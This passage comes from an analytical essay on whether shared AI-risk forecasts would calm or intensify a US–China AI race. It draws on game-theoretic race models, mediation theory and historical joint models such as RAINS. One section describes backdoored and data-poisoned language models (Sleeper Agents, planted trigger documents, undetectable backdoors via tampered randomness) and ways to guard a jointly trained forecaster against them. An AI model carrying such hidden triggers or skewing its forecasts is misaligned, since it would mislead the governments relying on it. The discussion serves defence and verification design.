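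Governments also do not decide as single actors. Roussel and colleagues, whose model of a pause treats each state as one rational actor, acknowledge that a US ruling party pursues its own interests over a four-year election cycle and may make choices that harm the country in the long run. Public opinion can also favour caution. In polling they cite, 64% of Americans thought that nobody should develop superintelligence until it was demonstrably safe and controllable. A forecast that convinced voters might therefore matter more than one that convinced officials, though perhaps only in countries where voters can remove the government.

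### A freeze that favours the rival

So far r has been the value of a freeze that lasts. A state that expects to fall behind during the freeze must also consider what happens if it breaks down. Suppose A believes that B would use the time to build up its chip industry, which the agreement does not cover. If the race then resumed, A's chance of winning would be 40% instead of 70%, and the race would be worth 0.63 to A. Racing today is worth 0.765 and a permanent freeze is still worth 0.8, so A should sign only if it puts the chance of a breakdown below about 21%. If the delay also gave researchers time to halve the risk of disaster, that limit would rise only to 26%.

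B could promise never to exploit its stronger position, but the promise would become harder to keep as B caught up. B would gain 0.085 by leaving the freeze at the outset, and 0.22 once its chance of winning had reached 60%. In Fearon's account of preventive war, this commitment problem drives a declining state to attack. Here it would drive A to race. A reliable forecast of B's industrial growth would show A how much it stood to lose by waiting.

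### Whether bargaining can close the gap

When two states want different things, one can compensate the other for agreeing to a deal. At a 10% risk, A gains 0.035 from a freeze and B loses 0.085, so A's gain is too small to compensate B unless A can offer something, such as access to chips, that is worth far more to B than A loses by providing it. If the agreed risk were 15%, A would gain 0.078 and B would lose only 0.053, so compensation could leave both better off. If a unit of value is worth the same to both states, their combined gain from a freeze becomes positive once the risk passes about 13%. This threshold is the same whichever state is ahead, but the odds of winning determine which state must be compensated. An agreed forecast could therefore bring about a deal even if one state would still rather race than accept a freeze without compensation.

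Payments have their own commitment problem. The leader has a reason to keep paying only while the laggard could still catch up, and a laggard paid in a single sum can take the money and keep racing. *The IAEA Solution*, another model from the Centre for the Governance of AI, explores paying in technology. The leader shares some of its discoveries if the laggard stays out of the most dangerous line of research. Because the laggard keeps learning, it could resume the race if the leader stopped sharing, which gives the leader a lasting reason to honour the bargain. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear power under a treaty in which they renounce nuclear weapons. But when the rewards of coming first are high, the bargain works in the model only if the gap between the rivals is neither too large nor too small. If the gap is large,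 the leader has little to fear, and if it is small, the laggard has too good a chance of winning to give up.

States will accept more danger in a race if losing it would hurt them less. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the winner could dominate the loser, which amounts to a lower e. Lowering e from 0.5 to 0.2 raises A's tolerance from 6% to 15% and B's from 23% to 42%. Their argument therefore supports a freeze only if it also makes victory less attractive compared with the present, which raises r. If A came to value the freeze at 0.95, it would want one at any level of danger. A binding promise to share the winnings would both lower e and raise r, since the loser would get more and the winner less. If the shares were equal, a state would face more danger by joining a race and gain nothing from it.

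Rivals could instead keep racing and ban only what both find intolerable. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, give two precedents. In the early 1960s the United States shared with the Soviet Union the basic design of locks that prevent the unauthorised detonation of nuclear weapons. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Suppose a similar ban cut the 10% risk to 6% and left the odds of winning unchanged. The value of the race would rise from 0.765 to 0.799 for A and from 0.585 to 0.611 for B. Both would gain, regardless of their disagreement over the status quo.

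Narrow limits can reduce a state's interest in a wider agreement. With the risk down to 6%, A is almost indifferent between racing and a freeze, so it has little reason to negotiate further. *Safety Not Guaranteed* describes a related effect, in which states respond to a safer technology by using it more recklessly. A limit may also change the odds of winning, which would revive the dispute over who benefits. Bucknall and colleagues think joint research on verification methods and shared protocols is among the more suitable kinds of cooperation, partly because other safety research can improve a rival's systems or expose secrets.

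The simplest reply is that these differences stop mattering when the risk is high enough. In the formula, no state tolerates a risk above 1 − r, even if it is certain to win. A never accepts a risk above 20% and B never accepts one above 50%, so if they agreed that the risk was above 50%, both would want the freeze whatever the odds of winning. Jones's three societies behave in much the same way, since all three stop when the danger doubles. But a government might accept almost any risk if the status quo is nearly as bad for it as disaster, perhaps because it expects to fall from power.

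Even so, in the earlier game a state whose rival was racing did better to join in, unless a second racer added to the danger. Without that added danger, standing aside is worth (1 − p)(1 − e) and joining is worth (1 − p)(1 − e(1 − q)). Since 1 − p cancels, a state with any enmity and any chance of winning will join, however high the risk. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches the same result in a fuller model, where two rivals decide when to deploy a general AI and a catastrophe would harm both equally. Tan calls the conditions in which each deploys even though it expects to lose by it the "suicide region", and finds that this region grows as the catastrophe gets worse. In this model, smaller disasters that serve as warnings do not stop the race either.

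The cancellation holds only if a state cannot reduce the danger by staying out. If A's programme alone carried a 10% risk, B would do better to stay out whenever joining would raise the total risk above about 31%. Tan also assumes that the race has already begun. He contrasts his result with a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon of the research organisation RAND, in which states choose at the outset whether to race, and mutual restraint can hold once the harm from a disaster exceeds the advantage of moving first. An alarming forecast would therefore probably do more good if it reached both governments before either had concluded that the other was racing.

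## The case that better information can make a race more dangerous

An accurate forecast that both governments trust can still do harm by showing each how its strength compares with the other's. A leading state that learns its rival is close behind has a reason to cut corners on safety, and the rival has a reason to cut more. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of this danger among teams of AI developers, but the same reasoning applies to states.

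### A race with three levels of information

In the two-state version, each state has a random capability between 0 and a maximum μ, with every value equally likely. Each state then chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A state's score is its capability minus s, and the state with the higher score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. As in the earlier games, a state values its own success at 1, disaster at 0 and its rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. Going from complete safety to no precautions adds 1 to a state's score, so when μ is high, capability matters more than recklessness.

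Suppose neither state knows any capabilities, even its own, so each has an even chance of winning. If a state lowers its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by about 0.01/μ. Each extra win is worth s × e, because the state's own success replaces its rival's. But the state would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases it has added 0.01 to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when s = μ/(2e), so

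risk = 1 − μ/(2e), or 0 if μ is at least 2e.

If each state knows its own capability x but not its rival's, it also knows its chance of winning, which is x/μ. A strong state will probably win anyway, so recklessness mostly endangers its own victory, while a weak state has less to lose. In equilibrium, where neither can do better by changing its choice, each sets its safety at x/(1 + e), up to a limit of 1. The stronger state always wins, and

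risk = 1 − 2μ/(3(1 + e)) if μ is below 1 + e, and (1 + e)²/(3μ²) otherwise.

When both capabilities are public, only the leader's advantage, Δ, matters. If the leader chooses safety s, the laggard can overtake it only by lowering its own safety to just under s − Δ. Its AI would then work with probability s − Δ, whereas letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). These are equal when s = Δ/e, so that is the highest level of safety the leader can choose without tempting the laggard to overtake. Averaging over all possible leads gives

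risk = 1 − μ/(3e) if μ is below e, and e/μ − e²/(3μ²) otherwise.

| What each state knows | Winner's safety (at most 1) | Risk if μ = 2, e = 1 | Risk if μ = 0.5, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | μ/(2e) | 0 | 0.50 |
| Its own capability | x/(1 + e) | 1/3 | 0.78 |
| Both capabilities | Δ/e | 5/12 | 0.67 |

With μ at 2 and e at 1, public information is the most dangerous. Suppose the two capabilities are 1.8 and 1.7. If each state knows only its own, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.9 and runs a 10% risk. If both capabilities are public, the leader sees that it is only 0.1 ahead and cuts its safety to 0.1, so the risk is 90%. If the capabilities are 1.8 and 0.2, public information helps, because the leader sees that its rival is too far behind to catch up and takes no risk. But in three-quarters of cases the lead is less than 1, and the leader gives up some safety to protect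 it.

When μ and enmity (e) are both 0.5, public information is safer than private information. At this μ, every state has low capability, so a state that knows only its own capability takes large risks even if its rival is weaker still. Public information lets a leader see that it is ahead, and because enmity is lower, a smaller lead is enough to make the laggard give up. If enmity stays at 0.5, public information becomes more dangerous than private information once μ passes about 1.7.

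The difference is larger when ability matters a great deal. If μ is 10 and e is 1, the risk is about 1% with private information and 10% with public information. This is because a reckless winner is likely under private information only if both states are weak, which becomes very rare as μ grows, while under public information the states only need to be similar in ability.

In the first example, most of the added danger comes from states learning their own capability. That raises the risk from 0 to 33%, and also learning the rival's capability raises it to 42%. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers in 2013 were close to being ignorant of their own capability, because they knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build or which methods would work. A good capability forecast would remove some of that ignorance even if it included no information about the rival.

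Information matters less when there are more competitors. With five teams, and μ and e still at 2 and 1, the risk is 60% if no one knows anything and about 67% in both other cases. So if each leading company counts as a separate competitor, hiding the gap between the United States and China would do little good.

### When a small lead decides less

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the higher score always wins, however small the lead. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allow for luck. In their model, a state's chance of winning is

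1 / (1 + exp(−m × its lead in score)),

where m is decisiveness, or how surely a small lead in performance wins the race. With m at 2, a lead of 0.1 gives a 55% chance of winning. With m at 50, it gives more than 99%. As m grows without limit, the model becomes the earlier one.

Decisiveness matters most when two states know that they are equal. If one of them lowers its safety slightly, its chance of winning rises by m/4 times the cut, and winning rather than losing is again worth s × e. The cut also lowers its expected payoff by half the size of the cut, because the state would have won half the time anyway. Both therefore choose a safety level of 2/(me), up to a limit of 1. With enmity at 0.9, they take no risk if m is 2, a risk of about 63% if m is 6, and about 89% if m is 20. Learning that a rival is equal is therefore dangerous only if a small advantage is likely to decide the race.

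When Emery-Xu and colleagues average over all possible capabilities, with μ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, public information is safer than private information until m reaches about 6, and more dangerous after that. But the extra danger does not keep growing. For the same μ and enmity, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas, which describe perfect decisiveness, give a risk of about 49% whether information is public or private. Emery-Xu and colleagues also find that learning their own capability never makes states safer.

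Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low early in a technology's development, when nobody knows what will work, and high once the method is clear. If so, the case for openness would weaken as AI matures. A capability forecast could also make a race seem more decisive by showing which investments are likely to succeed. What governments believe about decisiveness may matter as much as the truth. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that a state might cut corners merely because it thinks its rival sees the race as decisive, and they warn that unfounded hype about rapid, certain progress could raise the risk. In Roussel and colleagues' model of a pause, too, confidence that superintelligence can be built made racing more attractive.

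The danger grows if the loser's systems can also cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues consider a race in which both sides run risky tests before either wins, so overall safety depends partly on the eventual loser. Each state then benefits less from its own caution, and both take less care. This probably describes AI better than the basic model, since companies in both countries release powerful systems long before anyone wins.

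### How close American and Chinese models are

Much of the evidence on the gap between the United States and China comes from comparing closed models, which developers keep on their own computers, with open-weight models, which anyone can download. The best closed models are American and the best open-weight ones are Chinese. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how long ago a closed model first reached each open model's score. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind on 3 December 2026.

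The gap looks wider in hacking ability. In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI compared models on an index of cyber skills. The best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from China's Z.ai, scored about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). In August, Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reported that Britain's AI Security Institute had found a gap of four to seven months.

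These figures describe published models, and a state may be able to do more than its published models suggest. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. His measure also depends on release dates. Kimi was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and the figure rose to 93 days only because 29 more days had passed.

The measured gap between models also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compared models on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions, but eight to ten months on private tests. Developers can tune their models to public questions, which may explain some of the difference. When the American and British governments tested the cyberattack ability of Kimi K3, an earlier Chinese model, it scored 32.2%, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models (Shen,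 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*).

Model scores also don't show how fast each country could move if its government took charge. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that about 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022, and about 10% to China. The governments also have different information about each other. Anyone can examine an open-weight Chinese model in detail, while the best American models are available only through their developers, if at all. The race models' three levels of information treat both sides alike, so they don't quite describe this situation.

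Applying Armstrong and colleagues' model also requires knowing how much time a state could save by abandoning safety work, and nobody has a reliable figure for this. If it could save six months, a three-month lead would count as a Δ of 0.5, and with enmity at 1 the leader would run a 50% risk of disaster. A seven-month lead would let it take no risk, as would a three-month lead if enmity were 0.5. The published estimates of the gap are therefore consistent with anything from a dangerous race to a safe one.

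### Mistakes, treaties and distant laggards

In both models, a state that does not know its rival's capability still knows the correct odds of each possibility, but real governments are often wrong about their rivals. A government may greatly overestimate its rival, as the United States did with Soviet missiles in the 1950s, and take risks to close a gap that does not exist. A shared forecast could then make the race safer, even if the same forecast would be dangerous between two well-informed rivals that were nearly level.

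The models also leave out treaties. States in the models choose how much safety to give up, but they cannot agree on a minimum. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that agreements could prevent a race to the bottom, and that secrecy can make such agreements harder to reach. Inspectors checking a limit on AI would probably reveal much about each side's capability, so ending a race may require the same information that makes an unrestrained race more dangerous. The technology-sharing pact in *The IAEA Solution* can depend on the size of the gap between the rivals, so they would also need to know how large that gap is.

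In both models, too, a given gain in safety always reduces speed by the same amount, and both states know that amount. Real developers may not know how much a precaution will delay them, and some safety work also makes a system more useful. If governments overestimate how much precautions slow them down, evidence of the true delay could make them more careful, even in a close race.

It's also unclear whether a large gap is as reassuring as these models suggest. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a fear of disaster that lets two equal states pause may not restrain a state that is far behind. For example, a laggard with a 12% chance of winning if both pause can have a 38% chance if it races alone. Learning the true gap could therefore end a pause between states that had thought they were level. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, by contrast, the laggard gives up because it could not catch a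 distant leader even if it ignored safety entirely.

Emery-Xu and colleagues describe another model, by Stafford and colleagues, in which a larger gap raises the risk when enmity is high and lowers it when enmity is low. If the United States and China were hostile enough, publishing the gap between them could therefore be dangerous whether the gap is small or large.

### Forecasts of the danger itself

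In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the information is about capability. Both states already know how dangerous the technology is, since a winner that takes no precautions is certain to cause a disaster. A small change to the model shows what a risk assessment might do. Suppose the chance of disaster is d × (1 − s), where d is the danger without precautions. Suppose also that μ and e are both 1, and that neither state knows its own capability or its rival's.

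If both states believe that d is 0.4, they will take no precautions. Lowering safety by 0.01 gives a state about one extra win in 100, worth at least 0.6 each time, and adds only 0.004 to the risk in the half of cases that it would have won anyway. If d is really 1, disaster is then certain. If a shared risk assessment showed both states the true value, they would raise their safety to 0.5 and the risk would fall to 50% without any treaty, although the race would go on.

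Reassuring news has the opposite effect. If both states believe d is 1 when it is really 0.6, they choose a safety level of 0.5 and the true risk is 30%. When they learn that d is only 0.6, they drop all precautions and the risk doubles to 60%. So even an accurate risk assessment could make the race more dangerous if it corrected an exaggerated fear.

These results are compatible with Tan's finding that the size of a shared disaster has no effect on the decision to deploy, because the states in Tan's model choose only whether to deploy first. In the example above, a state also chooses how careful to be, and its own caution protects it whenever it wins. A frightening forecast might therefore make both states more careful even if it led neither to stop.

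Tan also considers states that each think their own system is safer than their rival's. This gives each an extra reason to deploy first, which Tan calls the "saviour premium". It equals the loss from a disaster multiplied by the difference between the two systems' chances of working safely, so it grows when states expect a disaster to be worse. Suppose success is worth 3 to the winner and nothing to the loser, both states lose 10 in a disaster, and development costs nothing. If each state thinks its own system has a 90% chance of working safely and its rival's only 70%, deploying first is better than letting the rival do so by 0.9 × 3 + 0.2 × 10 = 4.7. If a forecast convinces both states that they would lose 20 in a disaster, the advantage rises to 6.7.

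A shared assessment of both systems could remove one state's premium for deploying first. If the two governments agreed that the first state's system had a 90% chance of working and the second's only 70%, and disaster carried the larger loss, the second state would lose 1.9 by deploying first. It would rather let its rival go ahead. The first state would still deploy, so the shared assessment would not bring mutual restraint. The second government would also have to accept that its own programme was the more dangerous one, and act on that belief by letting its rival win.

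*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers some evidence that danger affects racers less than their position does. Raising the maximum risk from 0.6 to 0.9 made no significant difference to how often participants chose unsafe development, and their general willingness to take risks did not predict their choices either. Their choices depended on whether they had fallen behind and what their opponents had done before. The researchers found these patterns in exploratory analyses after both planned hypotheses had failed, so the findings need to be replicated. But the risk in this game fell on the individual player, and in Tan's model harm that falls on one player should deter unsafe development more than shared harm does.

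## Distrust of the forecaster and the proposal to build one jointly

A state has a reason to fake a forecast that would make its rival slow down. If Washington announced that any AI race carried a 40% chance of disaster, it would benefit from Beijing believing the figure, whether or not it was true, and Beijing would know that.

Economists call a message cheap talk if sending it requires no sacrifice and binds nobody. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows how much such a message can convey when the sender and receiver want different things. Suppose one state knows how dangerous a new line of AI research is, on a scale from 0 to 100 with every value equally likely, and its rival will set its caution equal to the danger it expects. If the sender wants the rival to be 10 points more cautious than the truth warrants, it cannot credibly report an exact number, because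 the rival expects it to exaggerate. It can convey at most whether the danger is above or below 30. The rival then sets its caution at 65 or 15, the middle of each range. When the danger is exactly 30, the sender wants a caution of 40, which is equally far from 15 and 65, so it gains nothing by lying. If the sender wants 25 or more points of extra caution, its messages convey nothing.

### Why a peace-loving mediator is hard to believe

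*Which Side Are You On?* (Kydd, 2003) found that neither side has much reason to believe a mediator who simply wants peace and warns that the other side will fight, so a neutral go-between may not overcome the distrust.

In an example that uses Kydd's parameters, two states dispute a territory worth 100. The holder has 60 and the challenger has 40. In a war, the holder would have a 40% chance of taking everything and would suffer losses of 30 from the fighting. The challenger's losses from the fighting would be between 0 and 40, and only the challenger knows the amount. If it is below 20, the challenger prefers war to the status quo. A mediator whose information about this is right 60% of the time advises the holder, which then decides how much to concede.

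| Mediator's information | Advice to the holder | Holder concedes | Chance of war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenger probably won't fight | Truth | 10 | 20% |
| Challenger probably won't fight | Lie | 18 | 3% |
| Challenger probably will fight | Truth | 18 | 5% |
| Challenger probably will fight | Lie | 10 | 30% |

A mediator who cares only about avoiding war will always warn that the challenger is ready to fight, so the holder ignores the warning. A mediator who would lose 30 from a war has reason to tell the truth, whether or not the challenger is ready to fight, only if it cares about the holder's share between about 0.8 and 1.4 times as much as the holder does. Kydd concludes that credible mediation makes conflict less likely, but with these figures the risk averages 12.5% with or without honest advice.

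Kydd illustrates the result with two warnings. In 1982 the US secretary of state, Alexander Haig, sent an envoy to tell Argentina's ruler, General Galtieri, that Britain would fight for the Falkland Islands. The warning was true, but Haig sympathised with Britain, and Galtieri did not believe it. In 1999 Russian officials told Serbia's president, Slobodan Milosevic, to take the threat of a NATO ground attack seriously, and he accepted NATO's terms. Kydd attributes the warning's success to Russia's known sympathy for Serbia.

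An institute known to favour restraint would have a similar problem getting its warnings about AI believed. Beijing might pay more attention to a Chinese laboratory that wanted to build superintelligence but had become afraid to do so. But the advisers a government trusts most may know the least about its rival. Kydd points out that Haig was better placed than a friend of Argentina to judge whether Britain would fight.

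A later paper by Kydd considers mediators who vouch for a rival's good faith. In a single encounter, they are credible only if they would rather both sides refuse to cooperate than have one exploit the other. A moderately biased mediator can also be credible if it expects to keep dealing with both sides. This is one reason to give any forecaster a long record to protect.

A machine could follow a rule that a human mediator who wanted peace would probably break. Kydd notes that some theories of mediation in effect assume the mediator is an automaton, which sometimes lets talks fail even when it has learned enough to save them, because otherwise every state would pretend to be strong. Suppose a weak state that passes as strong gains 20 if the talks succeed and loses 30 if they fail. It can expect to gain from bluffing unless the machine lets at least 40% of such talks fail.

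Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila (2020), in *Mediating Conflict in the Lab*, tested this theory on pairs of people who had to divide a resource. The participants were more honest with a mediator than with each other, as the theory predicts. But they reached peace no more often than without one, even when the mediator was a computer, because small departures from honesty were enough to cancel the benefit.

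### Reasons to distrust an AI forecaster

An AI system may favour one country even if nobody intends it to. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek repeated misleading Chinese government narratives four times as often as American models did. That result gives Washington reason to distrust DeepSeek's models. But the centre also decided which narratives counted as misleading, so Beijing has reason to distrust the test.

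Differences between models do not always follow national lines. In *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions Benchmark* (2025), Jensen and colleagues asked several models, most of them American, what states should do in a range of crises. China's Qwen2 and models from Meta and Google recommended escalation more often than models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The models also tended to recommend milder actions to China and Russia than to the United States and Britain. A similar bias could distort a forecast of how each government would respond to a broken agreement.

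Whoever supplies the training data can also deliberately introduce a fault. Researchers at Anthropic, Britain's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found in 2025 that 250 planted documents could make models of very different sizes produce gibberish whenever a chosen phrase appeared in the prompt. Shifting a forecast by a few points would take more subtlety, but it would be much harder to notice.

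A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a model's input contains a trigger. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. A forecaster with a similar fault could answer every test question accurately and understate the danger only when asked about a particular treaty.

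Inspection may not find such a fault. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser and colleagues proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that a dishonest trainer can add a backdoor that no practical amount of questioning will reveal. For one simple class of models, even an inspector with the complete model and its training data could not find it. The trainer in that case follows the agreed procedure exactly and tampers only with the random numbers. The proof does not cover the large language models that a forecaster would probably use, but nobody has a method that guarantees those models are free of backdoors.

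Even a faultless system can give a bad forecast if a government feeds it false evidence. Pozniak and Sania (2026) point out in *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* that such deception leaves little agreed truth to check an AI system's work against.

The two governments could address these fears by building the forecaster together. Joint work brings its own risks, such as the backdoors in jointly developed infrastructure that Bucknall and colleagues list. But negotiators have accepted shared models before, and weapons laboratories in rival states have worked together on measuring devices that both sides could trust.

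### The ocean mining model

In the late 1970s, about 150 countries negotiating a law of the sea disagreed over how much companies should pay to mine the deep seabed for nodules rich in nickel, copper and cobalt. Developed countries said the proposed fees would make mining unprofitable, while developing countries hoped for vast revenues. Nobody had yet run a commercial seabed mine, so neither side could cite real accounts.

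A team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) led by J. D. Nyhart had already built a computer model of such a mine, with support from a US government programme. *Deep Ocean Mineral Mining* (Doelling, 1978) explains that if a user entered a new depth for the site, the model recalculated the pumps, pipes and ship, then their costs, and finally the project's rate of return. Users could change nearly all of the model's almost 200 inputs. The team had produced more than three-quarters of its cost estimates independently of the four main mining consortia, although the consortia, banks and US agencies reviewed drafts.

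The model's standard assumptions gave a return of 18.14% a year, which was high enough to undermine the claim that companies could not afford the fees but too low to support hopes of a fortune. This made the model more credible, because the result disappointed both camps and so neither would have invented it.

Tommy Koh, the Singaporean ambassador who chaired the financial talks, encouraged delegates to question the MIT team at a seminar sponsored by Quaker and Methodist groups. Norway's delegate asked the team to test his own proposal, and the team showed him plausible conditions in which it would push returns below what Norway itself would accept. India's proposal did at least as badly, and both delegates revised their plans. After two years of such meetings, Koh proposed a compromise on payments, and its main elements survived the negotiating sessions of 1979 and 1980.

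Sebenius (1982), in *The computer as mediator*, studied four negotiations that used models. One advantage was that delegates could say the analysis had convinced them, which was easier than conceding to an opponent. Sebenius adds that a model may be irrelevant where the parties' basic values clash.

The later history of the seabed talks supports that warning. The United States and several other industrial countries rejected the convention in 1982, though not because of the payments. Braeuninger and Koenig (2000) attribute the opposition to the rules for making decisions about the seabed, which the mining model did not cover. In 1994 governments also set aside the detailed payment terms. Kirchain, Roth and colleagues (2019) had to build a new model of a payment system in *Report to the International Seabed Authority*. The authority's members were still negotiating the mining rules in July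 2026, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026).

The 18% estimate did not last either. In *A Pioneer Deep Ocean Mining Venture*, Nyhart, Triantafyllou and colleagues (1984) put the return at 9.21% after inflation, with a range from −6% under less favourable assumptions to 21.96% under more favourable ones. They acknowledged that nobody knew with confidence what a mine would cost. The figure that had helped delegates reach agreement was therefore very uncertain. A forecast of AI risk could also help governments agree while being badly wrong, and the consequences might be far worse than those of a mispriced mining licence.

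MIT built the model alone, and delegates learned to trust it by testing it. Nyhart later argued that negotiators should build models together. In *The Elements of Negotiation Management*, Nyhart and Samarasan (1987) expected joint model-building to expose unrealistic private assumptions and turn attention from fixed positions to the problem itself. They presented these benefits as hypotheses, without new research findings.

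### The acid rain model

European governments took a further step toward joint modelling during the Cold War. Sulphur from power stations and factories crossed borders and fell as acid rain, so each country's damage depended on its neighbours' emissions. In 1983 the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), near Vienna, began work on a model called RAINS. Countries from both sides of the East–West divide belonged to the institute. In the foreword to a book on the project, IIASA names Poland's meteorological institute as a major collaborator and credits several Dutch institutes with research and funding.

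RAINS estimated each country's emissions from its use of energy, traced where the wind would carry them and compared the amount that fell in each place with what the land could tolerate. This tolerable amount is the critical load, which AirClim's *The Convention on Long-range Transboundary Air Pollution* defines as the highest yearly deposition unlikely to harm natural ecosystems in the long term. The model could then search for the cheapest set of cuts that would meet a chosen limit in every place. If country i emits Eᵢ and removes Rᵢ, and a share tᵢⱼ of what remains falls on place j, the cuts must satisfy

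Σᵢ tᵢⱼ(Eᵢ − Rᵢ) ≤ Lⱼ,

where Lⱼ is the limit for that place.

Suppose a forest receives 10% of country A's sulphur emissions and 30% of country B's. Each country emits 100 units, so 40 fall on the forest, which can tolerate only 30. With equal cuts, each country must remove 25 units, or 50 in total. If B acts alone, it must remove only about 33. If every unit costs the same to remove, equal cuts cost 50% more. But B pays for everything under the cheapest plan, and the calculation does not determine whether that is fair.

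Governments could examine the RAINS model as well as receive its results. An early guide from IIASA included a sample session for users, and by the 1990s the model ran on an ordinary personal computer. Britain's environment department later helped pay for an analysis of the model's uncertainties by Suutari, Amann and colleagues, *From Economic Activities to Critical Load Exceedances in Europe*.

Negotiators used RAINS extensively in preparing a 1994 agreement on sulphur. According to IIASA's *The RAINS Model*, this was the first major environmental agreement to have a computer model at the centre of its negotiations. The institute also believes governments could not have negotiated a later agreement on several pollutants without a model like RAINS. But IIASA is judging its own work, and governments have reached other environmental agreements without a model, such as the Vienna Convention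 on the ozone layer, according to *Use of the RAINS model in acid rain negotiations in Europe*.

RAINS showed which countries' cuts would do the most good, but governments still had to decide how much damage to accept. In 1994 they aimed to close 60% of the gap between actual deposition and critical loads, and several then agreed to smaller or later cuts than the cheapest plan required. They also had an advantage that governments negotiating over AI would lack, because sulphur emissions are seldom treated as a military secret and neighbouring countries can measure the sulphur that reaches them.

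### A device that host and inspector must both trust

Nuclear inspectors work with evidence that really is secret. A 1987 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked identical from the outside. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how experts used a detector to tell the two missiles apart by the neutrons from their warheads.

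Confirming that a sealed container holds a real warhead is harder. A full radiation measurement could reveal how the weapon works, so the host will not let an inspector see it. The inspector cannot trust a result from a machine that the host controls. From 1996, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on devices with an information barrier, which hides the measurement and shows only a red or green light in answer to agreed questions, such as whether the container holds plutonium, whether the plutonium is weapons-grade and whether there is more than a set amount. Russian engineers built one such device with American support and demonstrated it in 2009.

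Both sides can study the plans, keep the electronics simple and test the device on material that is not secret. They can also build several copies and choose among them at random. Suppose they build ten, and a draw assigns one for use and five for the inspector to take apart. If the host has rigged a single copy, that copy has only a 10% chance of being used and a 50% chance of going to the inspector. The inspector cannot take home the device that measured the warhead, because its memory might contain secrets.

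These projects showed that rival laboratories could design such equipment together, but no treaty has yet relied on an information barrier to confirm that an object is a warhead. The device also could not detect whether the host had more warheads hidden elsewhere.

Fujimoto and Benz argue that AI lacks a comparable check. Trained experts can repeat a physical measurement such as a neutron count, but methods for reading the inner workings of an AI system do not yet give evidence that all experts would accept. Random selection would not help much either, because any backdoor would be in every copy of the program.

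### How two governments could build an AI forecaster

Two governments building a joint forecaster would first have to agree on its questions. They might never agree on whether AI had become dangerous, but they could more easily settle whether, by the end of 2028, any system had completed 80% of a sealed set of week-long research tasks without help. They would also need resolution rules covering who ran the test, what evidence counted and what happened if a laboratory refused access. Pozniak and Sania similarly recommend dividing foreign-policy work into bounded tasks that evaluators can check, and leaving people to combine the results.

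Clear rules make it harder to dispute an answer afterwards, but a government can still propose questions whose answers will favour it. If each side chose half of the questions, neither could keep an awkward subject off the list. The two sides would also need to agree on definitions. In *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, Thurnherr (2025) thinks government AI institutes can safely exchange definitions of AI incidents and standards for estimating risk, but leaves each country to decide what level of risk is acceptable.

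A joint forecaster would also need data from both sides, and even friendly governments are cautious about sharing it. Thurnherr, writing about a network of institutes that does not include China, still recommends withholding unreleased models' test results and weights (the numbers that store what a model has learned). Capability forecasts and risk estimates fall into a "gray area", partly because they could show a malicious user what would be worth stealing. The United States and China would presumably share even less, so the forecaster would have to learn mainly from published research, public tests and historical records.

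Each government could check the other's contributions for planted documents before training. The engineers could also train one version without the American material and another without the Chinese material. If the estimated risk rose from 20% to 35% when one country's documents were left out, they would know to examine those documents more closely. But the change might reflect real evidence rather than sabotage, and a well-hidden trigger might not affect the ordinary forecasts.

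Both governments would also need to inspect the training. Engineers from each could approve the code, record the order of the data and repeat the training in their own data centre to see whether they got the same model. Different chips can produce slightly different results, so the engineers would need to agree in advance how closely the models had to match. Neither side should choose the random numbers used in training alone, because Goldwasser and colleagues showed that whoever chooses them can plant a backdoor. Each government could instead send the other a sealed number, and the engineers would use the sum after both had been opened. This would block that route to a backdoor, but not a trigger hidden in data that both had approved. The governments would also have to train the model from scratch, since an existing American or Chinese model could contain hidden faults. A new model might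 be expensive and less capable.

The Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over one another, dealt with a simpler version of this problem. As Bucknall and colleagues explain, the observed country could inspect the aircraft before the flight to confirm that it carried only the agreed sensors. It could also insist on supplying the aircraft itself. Each government could similarly run its own copy of an AI forecaster on its own computers, much as ministries could run RAINS.

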